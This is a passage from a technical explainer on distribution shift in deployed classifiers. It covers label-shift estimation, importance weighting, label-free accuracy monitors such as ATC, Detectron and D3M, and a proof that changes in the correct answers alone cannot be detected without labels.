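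The bound's form is more useful than its numbers, because with the constant in the proof it applies to the example only with at least about 160,000 labeled cases. The actual uncertainty is much smaller than the bound suggests. With 1,000 deployment patients, the measured 31% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Solving for π divides that error by 0.7, the difference between the test's positive rates for the sick and the healthy. If we treat the 80% and 10% as exact, the estimate of 30% therefore has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A weaker test, positive for only 40% of the sick, would roughly double it to about 4.1 points.

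The same algebra justifies using black-box shift detection (BBSD) to test for label shift. Because the matrix is invertible, different class proportions always produce different prediction rates. Under the three assumptions, the prediction rates therefore change if and only if P(Y) changes, so a two-sample test on the predictions also tests whether the distribution of the unseen labels has changed.

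Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST by removing a fraction of the images of the digit 5 from the reference data. When they removed half, a KS test on the classifier's output had more power than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as an ideal test that compared the true labels. Training the classifier for longer raised the KS test's power further.

### Estimating the proportions from probabilities

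BBSE in its basic form counts predicted classes and ignores how confident the classifier was. An older method uses the probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had in mind a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then applied to a population in which few are sick. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved data. It starts from the reference proportions and repeats two steps:

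1. For every deployment case, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of the current estimate of that class's proportion to its reference proportion, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
2. Average these corrected probabilities over all deployment cases to get a new estimate of the proportions.

In the example, 47% of reference patients with a positive test were sick (80 of 170), as were 2.4% of those with a negative test (20 of 830). The first pass leaves these probabilities unchanged, and their average over the deployment patients is 0.31 × 47% + 0.69 × 2.4% = 16.3%. With that estimate, the probabilities rise to 61% after a positive test and 4.1% after a negative test, and their average becomes 21.7%. The next passes give 25.4% and 27.5%, and the estimate settles at 30%, the same answer as BBSE. The two methods agree here because a yes-or-no test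 gives no information beyond the prediction. EM has more information to use when a classifier outputs a range of scores.

The procedure finds the proportions that make the observed inputs most likely. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local optimum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that it cannot, because the likelihood function is concave. The last pass also gives corrected probabilities for each patient without retraining.

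Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on simulated data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 cases from two equally common classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 in which one class made up between 10% and 90%. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion-matrix method may have done worse partly because they estimated the matrix on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new cases. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised its accuracy on the 10% sets from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true proportions. A likelihood-ratio test for changed proportions, at the 0.01 level, detected a change in all ten runs for every changed mixture and in none for the unchanged one.

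EM depends on the classifier's probabilities being calibrated. For example, of the cases it gives an 80% probability of belonging to a class, 80% should belong to it. Neural networks are typically overconfident. Alexandari and colleagues corrected this on held-out reference data by dividing the network's raw scores by one fitted number and adding a fitted constant for each class. After this correction, EM did better than BBSE and a regularized variant of BBSE on MNIST, two sets of photographs and eye scans from diabetic patients. Dividing without adding the constants tended to work less well, possibly because it left some classes systematically overestimated.

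In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true label proportions if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also show that BBSE is roughly the same estimator with a very coarse calibration that keeps only the predicted class. In their experiments, EM with a finer calibration had two to ten times lower squared error. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with the finer calibration as the best performer.

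The advantage shrinks on other data. Moreo compared 13 methods on ten datasets of structured records with four kinds of classifier. The average rank was 4.50 for a version of BBSE that uses probabilities and 4.59 for EM with the extra calibration. A third approach, which matches the whole distribution of scores, had the best average rank, 4.09. Badly calibrated classifiers hurt EM most. On a spam dataset with a naive Bayes classifier, a model known for poor calibration, EM misjudged the share of spam by 11.9 points on average and the BBSE variant by 2.4. An operator who cannot calibrate the model therefore has good reason to prefer BBSE.

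### Detecting an outbreak case by case

Assuming a particular kind of shift can also make an alarm faster, because the detector has to look for only one kind of change. In *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, Evans and G'Sell (2021) use the example of dengue, a viral infection that clinics often misdiagnose. A classifier estimates whether a patient has dengue from temperature, vomiting and white-cell count, and Evans and G'Sell treat an outbreak as label shift.

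For each new patient, the detector needs the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable this input is after the change than before it. Estimating that ratio for high-dimensional inputs is usually hard. Under label shift, it is a linear function of the classifier's probability s(x):

λ(x) = [ π₁/π₀ − (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀) ] s(x) + (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)

where π₀ is the old prevalence and π₁ the new one. In the running example, with a rise from 10% to 30%, a positive test gives λ = 1.82 and a negative test 0.83. The CUSUM procedure, a standard method for detecting changes, keeps a running score R:

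R_t = max(1, R_{t−1}) × λ(x_t)

Five positive tests in a row raise R from 1 to 20, and negative tests bring it back down. The operator raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 patients apart on average, and it would take roughly 120 patients to detect the rise to 30%. If the new prevalence is unknown, Evans and G'Sell average the score over a range of possible prevalences.

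Their method detected changes faster than other detectors in simulations where label shift held, and it still performed well when that assumption was mildly violated. But a faulty thermometer that reads too high would also raise the classifier's probabilities. The detector would then correctly report a change, but the clinic would mistake it for an outbreak.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

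Now suppose the change from 17% to 31% positive tests is covariate shift. P(Y|X) is then the same as before, so 47% of patients with a positive test are sick, and 2.4% of those with a negative one. The model's accuracy on each kind of input has not changed either. Only the mix of inputs has, and importance weighting corrects for it by giving each reference case the weight

w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_ref(x)

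The weighted share of correct predictions in the reference data then estimates accuracy in deployment. A positive test has a weight of 0.31/0.17 = 1.82, and a negative test has a weight of 0.69/0.83 = 0.83. The same calculation works under label shift, but the weights depend on the class instead of the input. The table applies both calculations to the 1,000 reference patients.

| Patients | Reference | Weight, label shift | Deployment, label shift | Weight, covariate shift | Deployment, covariate shift |
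|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 80 | 3.00 | 240 | 1.82 | 146 |
| Healthy, positive test | 90 | 0.78 | 70 | 1.82 | 164 |
| Sick, negative test | 20 | 3.00 | 60 | 0.83 | 17 |
| Healthy, negative test | 810 | 0.78 | 630 | 0.83 | 673 |
| All positive tests | 170 | | 310 | | 310 |
| Prevalence | 10% | | 30% | | 16% |
| Accuracy | 89% | | 87% | | 82% |

With real inputs such as X-rays, the operator has to estimate the weights. A common way to do this is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from deployment cases, as in a classifier two-sample test, and convert its probabilities into odds. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of coming from deployment, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Lipton and colleagues object that this heuristic doesn't guarantee correct weights.

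If the weights were exactly known and none exceeded B, importance weighting could renew a certificate, because Hoeffding's inequality would still apply to the weighted errors, with a margin B times as wide. For 10,000 reference cases and B = 1.82, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. But if a group of patients makes up 1% of the reference data and half of the deployment data, its weight is 50, and the margin is far too wide to be useful.

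The method also fails for inputs that never occurred in the reference data, since no weight can make up for missing cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to estimate deployment error when only some reference cases have labels. Hospitals, for example, often confirm a diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor chose to examine further, and these patients may differ from the others. The estimate also requires that the choice of whom to examine was as good as random among patients with the same features.

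### The same inputs, two different accuracies

Both halves of the table contain 310 positive and 690 negative tests, and the operator sees only these counts. The operator cannot tell from them whether accuracy is 87% or 82%. Testing more patients would not help, because both assumptions predict the same rate of positive tests at any sample size. The difference also matters for treatment, because a patient with a positive test has a 77% chance of being sick under label shift and a 47% chance under covariate shift.

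Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues give the general form of this example. The inputs of two classes follow two normal distributions, and the classes are mixed in the proportions α and 1 − α in the reference data. In deployment, the inputs follow a mixture of the same two distributions in the proportions β and 1 − β. This could be label shift, with the classes now in those proportions, but covariate shift explains the inputs equally well. The classifier's error generally differs between the two cases. When it does, a method that estimates the error correctly in one case will be wrong in the other, even with perfect knowledge of the reference distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs.

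Moreo's experiments show that correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than making no correction. Moreo simulated label shift by changing the class proportions in samples of 250 records, and covariate shift by mixing film and business reviews from different websites. The methods that best estimated class proportions under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other. Under covariate shift, counting the classifier's predictions gave better estimates than EM, the BBSE variant and the score-matching method, which all correct for label shift.

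Someone who wants to estimate something other than accuracy still has to choose which kind of shift to assume. Moreo considers three tasks: estimating the proportion of positives in any set of cases, calibrating a classifier on new data, and predicting its accuracy. For two classes, he proves that a perfect method for any one of these tasks would also give a perfect method for the other two.

### Choosing by cause and effect

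If the inputs can't show which assumption is right, knowledge of how the data arise might. Lipton and colleagues argue that P(X|Y) should stay the same when Y causes X, as diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak changes how many people have pneumonia but not what pneumonia does to the lungs. When the inputs cause the output, P(Y|X) should stay the same instead, so a change in the inputs is covariate shift. For example, if a model predicts lung cancer from smoking and age and the patients become older, the risk for a smoker of a given age should not change.

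An operator can use this reasoning to work out which part of the distribution should survive a change that affects only the cause, but not to confirm that the change affected only the cause. News of an outbreak may bring people with mild coughs to the hospital, and then sick patients no longer look like the sick patients in the reference data. Lipton and colleagues concede that neither assumption holds when a variable affects both inputs and outputs. Age could be such a variable if older patients get pneumonia more often and show different symptoms. Many medical models also combine risk factors with symptoms, so their inputs include both causes and effects of the disease.

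Specialists can disagree about the kind of shift even in a simple case. The paper introducing Head2Tail, a calibration method for data in which some classes have become rare, describes this change as covariate shift. Moreo considers it label shift, because only the class proportions have changed.

### When both kinds of shift happen together

Recent work relaxes the two assumptions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is insufficient for common tasks, and studies a model that combines them. In factorizable joint shift, the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one is a product of two functions:

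P_dep(x, y) / P_ref(x, y) = u(x) × v(y)

The shift is a covariate shift if v is constant and a label shift if u is constant. The model also covers one followed by the other, in either order, as when an outbreak begins and older patients start to arrive.

Allowing for a mixture is more realistic, but unlabeled data alone cannot determine u or v, because for any choice of v there is a u that reproduces the deployment inputs exactly. In the running example, one combination leaves the prevalence at about 10% and lowers accuracy to 78%. Another raises the prevalence to 42%, with an accuracy of 83%. In both cases, 31% of tests are positive. An operator who allows for a mixture therefore needs a further restriction on u or v, and has to justify that too.

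Another relaxation, generalized label shift, requires only some representation of the inputs, not the inputs themselves, to keep the same distribution within each class. For example, this assumption could still hold after a new X-ray machine changes the image contrast, if the representation ignored contrast. The operator would then have to know which representation is stable.

### Checking the assumption

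Unlabeled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is wrong. Under label shift, the deployment inputs are a mixture of the same class distributions as before, in new proportions (*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, 2025). In the example, the share of positive tests must therefore lie between 10%, if nobody is sick, and 80%, if everyone is. If only 5% of a large group tested positive, solving for π would give a prevalence of −7%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* notes that such impossible values can occur. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero, which is reasonable if the negative values come from sampling noise but can hide a violation of the assumption.

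More features allow a stricter check. Suppose 60% of sick patients and 5% of healthy patients in the reference data had a fever, or 10.5% overall. If the prevalence has risen to 30%, label shift implies that 21.5% of patients now have a fever. If only 12% do, either the assumption or the 30% estimate is wrong. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which weights the reference cases by the estimated class ratios and compares them with the deployment inputs using a kernel distance, as in maximum mean discrepancy. A distance larger than sampling error can explain is evidence against label shift.

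Passing the check does not establish label shift, because covariate shift would fit the same inputs. Covariate shift allows P(X) to change in any way, as long as no new kinds of input appear, so no set of unlabeled inputs that meets this condition can contradict it. The lack of contrary evidence in the inputs is therefore no reason to assume covariate shift.

Both assumptions can be tested with some labels from deployment. Maia Polo and colleagues test whether P(X|Y) has changed by shuffling, within each class, which cases are marked as reference and which as deployment. To test whether P(Y|X) has changed, they fit one model of it to labeled cases from both datasets, replace the deployment labels with random draws from that model, and check whether the real labels look different. This test's false-alarm rate stays near its limit only if the model is accurate.

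*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) builds a sequential test from labeled and unlabeled data using a model's predictions. The same kind of deviation from the null hypothesis is evidence that P(Y) has changed if the analyst assumes P(X|Y) is fixed, and evidence that P(Y|X) has changed if the analyst assumes P(X) is fixed.

An operator can also use labels to check a correction they already have in mind. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers cases where a regulator or an earlier experiment has suggested how far the class proportions have moved, and confirmed outcomes arrive slowly, one at a time. Its test checks whether these outcomes are consistent with the proposed correction, and the operator can look at the result after every case without invalidating it. The test does not measure the size of the shift. For that, the paper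 still recommends BBSE and similar methods when enough unlabeled data are available.

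## The case for raising an alarm only when accuracy is likely to fall

An operator often needs to know only whether the model still works, not what kind of shift has occurred. Developers train many models to ignore certain changes, such as by showing them moved or recolored copies of each image, so the inputs can change enough to trigger a two-sample test without reducing accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore argue that a detector should take the deployed model into account. The size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a failed database join can wipe out a whole group of features with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another feature can harm it badly.

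In simulations by Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, most shifts did not detectably raise a model's average error, even though they were designed to hurt the models. The researchers trained models on data from which they had removed most cases on one side of a feature's median, or all cases in one category, and then let the missing cases reappear in deployment. A monitor with access to the true errors detected a rise in the average error in 1,218 of 7,273 such shifts, or 17%. The share could be quite different for naturally occurring shifts.

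To raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, a monitor must relate something it can measure on unlabeled inputs to the model's accuracy, and every method needs an assumption to do this.

### Reading accuracy off the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the highest one serves as a measure of confidence. If the probabilities were calibrated in deployment, the average confidence would equal the accuracy. But a classifier calibrated on reference data usually loses its calibration when the data shift. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses only a cutoff:

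1. Give each reference case a score, such as the classifier's confidence.
2. Choose the threshold t so that the share of reference cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases.
3. Take the share of deployment cases below t as the estimate of the error in deployment.

The pneumonia detector is wrong on 10% of reference cases. Suppose its confidence is also below 0.72 on 10% of reference cases, though not necessarily the same ones. If its confidence is below 0.72 for 18% of new patients, ATC estimates an error of 18% and an accuracy of 82%. This estimate assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift.

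In tests on image and text data, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The gain was smaller in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023), which compared estimators on 11 image datasets. ATC's estimates were off by 6.7 points on average, compared with 10.6 for average confidence and 6.9 for a newer method, confidence optimal transport.

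The direction of the errors matters more to an operator. ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of the shifts, by 8.4 points on average. The overestimate tended to grow as true accuracy fell, which made the estimates least reliable for the worst-performing models. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC, like every method of this kind, must fail on some shifts.

### Training models to disagree

Reference data do not settle how to classify inputs unlike any they contain. Two models can fit last year's patients equally well and still give different answers for a new kind of patient, and then at least one of them is wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues built a test on this observation and called it the Detectron. It tries to train classifiers that do as well as the deployed model on the reference data but contradict it on the new inputs:

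1. Train a classifier of the same type as the deployed model to give the correct answers on the labeled training data and to contradict the deployed model on N new inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which it succeeded and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. The disagreement rate is the share of the N inputs on which at least one of them contradicted the model.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with N unseen reference cases in place of the new inputs.
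4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new inputs exceeds 95% of the rates from step 3.

The loss function for training each classifier g has two parts:

loss = sum over training cases of −ln g(correct class) + λ × sum over new inputs of the average of −ln g(c) over every class c except the model's answer

The second part rewards g for spreading its probability over the other classes. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of new inputs. With 50 new inputs, contradicting the model on all of them adds 50/51 to the reward, less than one more correct answer on the training data would add. So g contradicts the model only where this doesn't lower its accuracy on the training data.

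Step 3 is necessary because a flexible classifier trained for too long learns to contradict the model on old and new inputs alike, so the rate of disagreement no longer differs between them. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training when performance on held-out reference data drops by more than 5%.

On the CIFAR images, the model was more accurate on the inputs that no classifier had contradicted, so disagreement did help indicate its errors. The test can also work with as few as 10 to 50 inputs. But step 3 calibrates it against unchanged data, so an alarm is formally evidence that the inputs have changed, and the deployed model may still be right about every contested case. If the model is a rule with a single adjustable cutoff, there is almost no room for alternative classifiers, so the test could raise no alarm while the rule fails.

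### Turning disagreement into a bound on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to calculate how inaccurate the model could have become. They assume that one function y* gives the correct answer for every input, so a model's error is its disagreement with y*. For a model h and any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy:

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement of h and h′ in deployment − their disagreement on the reference data

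It follows directly that

deployment error = reference error + Δ(h, y*)

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a classifier h′ that they train to agree with the model on reference data and to disagree with it as much as possible in deployment. They assume that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), in other words that the correct answers do not open a wider gap than the critic can. With n reference cases and m deployment cases, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

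deployment error ≤ observed reference error + observed Δ(h, h′) + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm )

Suppose the detector's error on 10,000 reference cases is 10%, and the critic's predictions differ from the detector's on 3% of those cases and on 15% of 10,000 new patients. The discrepancy is 12 points, and the margin for δ = 0.05 is 2.7 points. The error in deployment is then at most 10 + 12 + 2.7 = 24.7%.

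The critic is a simple function, linear in the network's internal features or its outputs. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that such functions can classify well even after large shifts, so y* should behave like one of them. They also choose the critic to contradict this particular model, which gives it an advantage over y*, since the correct answers do not depend on which model the developers trained. But they acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound it supports. The theorem replaces a claim about accuracy with one that is more intuitive, but the operator cannot check either claim without labels.

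In experiments, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts when the critic used the network's outputs, but it was looser than ATC's estimates, at 15.0 points from the true error on average. It held for only 75% of shifts when developers had used domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of reference and deployment data hard to tell apart. Checking whether the model agrees with a critic of discrepancy Δ would tell the two datasets apart with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2, or 70% for Δ = 0.4. This training therefore limits how large a discrepancy the critic can reach, without necessarily correcting the model's mistakes.

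The bound also depends on finding a strong critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the loss functions used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can fail to find the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data. If both datasets count equally, the ideal critic contradicts the model on every input that is more common in deployment than in the reference data. Marchant and colleagues' formulas imply that with ten classes, a critic trained with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss does so only on inputs more than 1.8 times as common. For Detectron's loss, the factor is nine, at least where the model's answer is correct. The critic then finds too little disagreement, and the bound looks tighter than it should.

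Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. It rewards the critic for disagreeing with the model, however the critic spreads the remaining probability. This loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, but the bound still failed more often than it should have when the chosen risk δ was very small.

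### D3M's three stages

Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new classifiers for every check. That is costly for a large model, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep the records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, that draws alternative predictions at random instead:

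1. **Train.** The model consists of a network that turns an input into features and a "Bayesian" last layer that turns the features into class scores. An ordinary last layer gives one score per class, but this one gives a normal distribution of possible scores. Training favors distributions that make the correct label likely and penalizes those that stray far from a standard normal. The model's official prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
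2. **Calibrate.** Take m unlabeled reference cases that were not in the training data. For each case, draw K sets of scores, divide them by a number called the temperature, convert them into probabilities, and draw a class at random according to those probabilities. This gives K alternative lists of m predictions. Compute the share of cases on which each list differs from the official predictions, and store the largest share. Repeat this with T different samples.
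3. **Deploy.** Collect m new inputs and compute the largest disagreement in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored values, for example the value that 95% of them fall below.

Stage 3 needs only the model and the stored numbers. If the inputs have not changed, the false-alarm rate is about α by construction.

D3M uses random draws in place of Detectron's search for a classifier that disagrees. They are a weak substitute because the draws for different inputs are independent, so a list of predictions does not come from a single alternative model. The disagreement mainly reflects how uncertain the model is. Suppose each of 50 inputs has a 20% chance of drawing a class other than the official prediction. A typical list then disagrees on 20% of the inputs, and the largest disagreement among 100 lists is about 34%. If the chance rises to 30% in deployment, the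 largest disagreement rises to about 46%. D3M therefore resembles ATC in that both respond to falling confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues found that sampled scores mostly agreed with the official prediction because only the last layer varies. They added the temperature and the random choice of class to get more variety. The temperature needs careful tuning, because too high a value can make the monitor raise an alarm every time. The monitor's detection rates also varied more between runs than those of other methods.

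### What D3M assumes about the correct answers

D3M's guarantees cover problems with two classes, and the paper's appendix states their assumptions. A function g gives the correct label of every input in training, and another function, g′, does so in deployment. A model has deteriorated if its error in deployment, measured against g′, exceeds its error in training, measured against g. This definition allows correct labels to change, but the lemma that links deterioration to disagreement assumes g = g′, which means every input must have the same correct label in deployment as in training.

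Under that assumption, whenever the deployed model's accuracy falls, its disagreement with some alternative model rises. The function g is itself an alternative model that fits the training data perfectly, and the deployed model disagrees with g more often when it makes more errors. The lemma adds two conditions for the converse, that more disagreement implies lower accuracy. The total variation distance between the training and deployment inputs, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event, must be at most κ. The disagreement between the deployed model and some alternative must also rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the training data.

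These two conditions contradict each other. Disagreement between the two models is an event, so its probability can differ by at most κ between the two distributions, and κ is less than 2(κ + ε) in any case of interest. The lemma therefore identifies no situation in which a rise in disagreement proves a loss of accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee for an idealized D3M that can search every model with a low enough error on the training data. Its false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. But the theorem covers only shifts in which none of those models disagrees with the deployed one more often than before. If a shift leaves accuracy intact but makes some of them disagree with it more often, an alarm does not count as false under the theorem, though the operator would consider it false.

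The detection guarantee also has a gap, because the idealized test compares only the largest disagreement any alternative can reach on each dataset. Suppose the model's error is 10%. An alternative with the same error may be wrong about different cases, so the two can disagree on up to 20% of the training distribution. A second alternative might disagree with the model on 2% of training inputs and 15% of deployment inputs. That increase is a clear warning, but 15% is below the 20% already reached in training. If no alternative exceeds 20% in deployment, the detection rate stays near α however many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate model reduces the problem. With an error of 2%, the largest disagreement in training would be at most 4%, and 15% would stand out.

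### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This can be easier than the original task. They describe an image classifier that does well on photographs of celebrities in general but poorly on men with blond hair, and an error predictor only has to recognize those men. Their method works in three steps:

1. On labeled cases that the main model has not trained on, train the error predictor.
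2. On further labeled cases, choose one cutoff for what counts as a high error and another above which a predicted error gets a flag. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of the flags are false, pick the one that catches the most high errors.
3. In deployment, track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm when it implies that high errors have become more common by more than a tolerance.

In the simplest case, a high error means a wrong answer. Suppose the pneumonia detector is wrong on 10% of reference cases, and the predictor flags 8% of all reference cases, made up of 6.4 points of real errors and 1.6 points of false flags. If it flags 14% of new patients, subtracting the 1.6 points leaves an error rate of at least 12.4%. With enough data, this raises an alarm because it exceeds 10%. The margins for sampling error come from confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that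 hold at all times at once, so the operator can check for an alarm after every patient. Podkopaev and Ramdas had used them in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) to monitor errors with true labels.

The predictor does not need to be very accurate. In one set of experiments, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the flags caught between 40% and 90% of the high errors. The guarantee against false alarms requires that false flags never make up a larger share of all cases in deployment, averaged over time, than in the reference data. If the flagged group grows from 8% to 14% of all cases and a fifth of its members are still false flags, the share of false flags rises from 1.6% to 2.8%, and the assumption fails. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption holds exactly, but they found only small violations in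 realistic settings.

They prefer a more sensitive version of the test, which compares the 12.4% with only the errors that the predictor caught before (6.4%), instead of with all errors (10%). This version raises alarms earlier, but its guarantee covers only the errors that the predictor can catch. If those become more common while the others become rarer, the test can raise an alarm even though overall accuracy has not changed.

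### When the correct answers change

All these monitors use correct answers only from reference data and receive only inputs from deployment. If P(X) stays the same, whatever they compute has the same distribution as if nothing had happened, however much the correct answers have changed. Their alarm rate then equals their false alarm rate.

The new guideline in the earlier example lowers the detector's accuracy from 90% to 84% without any change in the patients. The share of cases below ATC's threshold is still 10%, so the estimated accuracy remains 90%. The error predictor still flags 8% of patients, because it learned which ones the detector used to get wrong. Detectron and D3M still raise alarms only at their usual false-alarm rate.

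Rosenfeld and Garg's bound becomes wrong. Every critic disagrees with the model equally often on both datasets, so the discrepancy is zero. With 10,000 cases in each dataset, the bound is 10% plus a margin of 2.7 points, while the true error is 16%. A better critic would not help, because even if training produced one that matched the new guideline exactly, it would disagree with the model on 16% of both the old and the new patients.

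When the inputs change along with the answers, the monitors respond, but their estimates still rely on the old relation. Suppose the patients also become easier to diagnose, so that the share with low confidence falls from 10% to 7%. ATC would estimate an accuracy of 93%. That might be right if the old relation still held, but the guideline causes another six patients in every hundred to be misclassified, so the accuracy would be 87%. The operator would see an improvement although accuracy had fallen. Label shift can cause the same kind of error, since it also changes P(Y|X).

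Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without labels, and Marchant and colleagues limit their analysis to it.

### Replaying known changes on labeled data

Operators without labels may still have other evidence. Leest and colleagues use logs of how a system produced its inputs. They describe a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less and be more likely to leave, or a failed join may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. In the second case, the relation between recorded listening and leaving has changed, as it would under concept drift, although the subscribers behave as before.

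Leest and colleagues simulated both causes, then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of leavers it catches. Importance weighting treats the change as a new mix of subscribers. The version of optimal transport they used pairs new cases with reference cases and assumes that the outcomes have not changed. The table shows each estimate's average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

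| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join fails for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method does well only when its assumption about the cause is right, and when both causes are at work, it is better to assume that nothing has changed. Counterfactual model testing combines the two:

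1. Use the logs to find which steps in the data pipeline have changed, for example how often a join now fails.
2. Damage the labeled reference data in the same way, for example by removing the same share of subscribers' ages.
3. Reweight the reference cases so that the unaffected features match those in deployment.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its answers with the known labels.

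In simulations of missing data at the streaming service, the resulting estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The test can also predict how much a repair would help. In one simulated week at the service, a join failed for a substantial share of records, but fixing it would have improved accuracy little, and correcting a changed payment code would have improved it most. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent detectors, including those of Amoukou and Nguyen and their colleagues, because none of them connects an alarm to an operational response.

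The method can handle the apparent concept drift from a failed join because the logs record what happened. It still assumes that, for given values of the unaffected features, the other features and the outcomes have the same distribution as before, and pipeline logs cannot confirm this. When Leest and colleagues followed the streaming model over twelve weeks, their estimates were better on average than importance weighting but missed a sharp deterioration in week 8. The deterioration occurred even without the faults they had added, and its cause is unknown. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, but the labels that would have shown this took 37 days to arrive.

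## The case that only labels can settle the question

Better methods might have caught the streaming service's decline in week 8 before the labels arrived. But a proof of a few lines shows that if the correct answers change and the inputs do not, no method can detect the change without labels.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the pneumonia detector is in one of two worlds. In the first, nothing has changed since the hospital tested it, and it is correct for 90% of patients. In the second, the hospital receives the same kinds of X-rays, but every X-ray that used to mean pneumonia now means no pneumonia, and vice versa. The detector gives the same answers as before, so it is correct for only 10% of patients.

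A monitor without labels computes some statistic S and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold c. S may depend on the new X-rays, the labeled reference data, the detector's outputs and random numbers. The reference data and the detector are the same in both worlds, and the new X-rays come from the same distribution P(X). S therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and

P(S > c when every answer is the opposite) = P(S > c when nothing has changed)

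The left side is the monitor's power against the reversal, and the right side is its false-alarm rate, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% detects the reversal 5% of the time. The operator could do as well by ignoring the X-rays and raising an alarm at random one time in twenty. Collecting more X-rays or choosing a better S doesn't change this.

No hospital expects a complete reversal, but the proof applies to any change in P(Y|X) alone because it uses only the fact that P(X) is the same in both worlds. It therefore covers the new guideline that lowers the detector's accuracy to 84%.

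If the inputs also change slightly, a monitor's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the whole batch of inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) applies this bound, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, to models that rank stocks. If the distance for a batch of 1,000 patients is 0.03, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change at most 8% of the time. Because the bound depends on the whole batch, a monitor can detect patients becoming more similar to one another even if each patient, taken alone, looks the same as before.

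Sanderink also tested the bound on the CIFAR photographs by pooling predicted errors over 10,000 images. The monitor was scored by AUROC, which is 1 when it separates failures from normal operation perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. It scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only their labels had changed.

### When accuracy is identifiable

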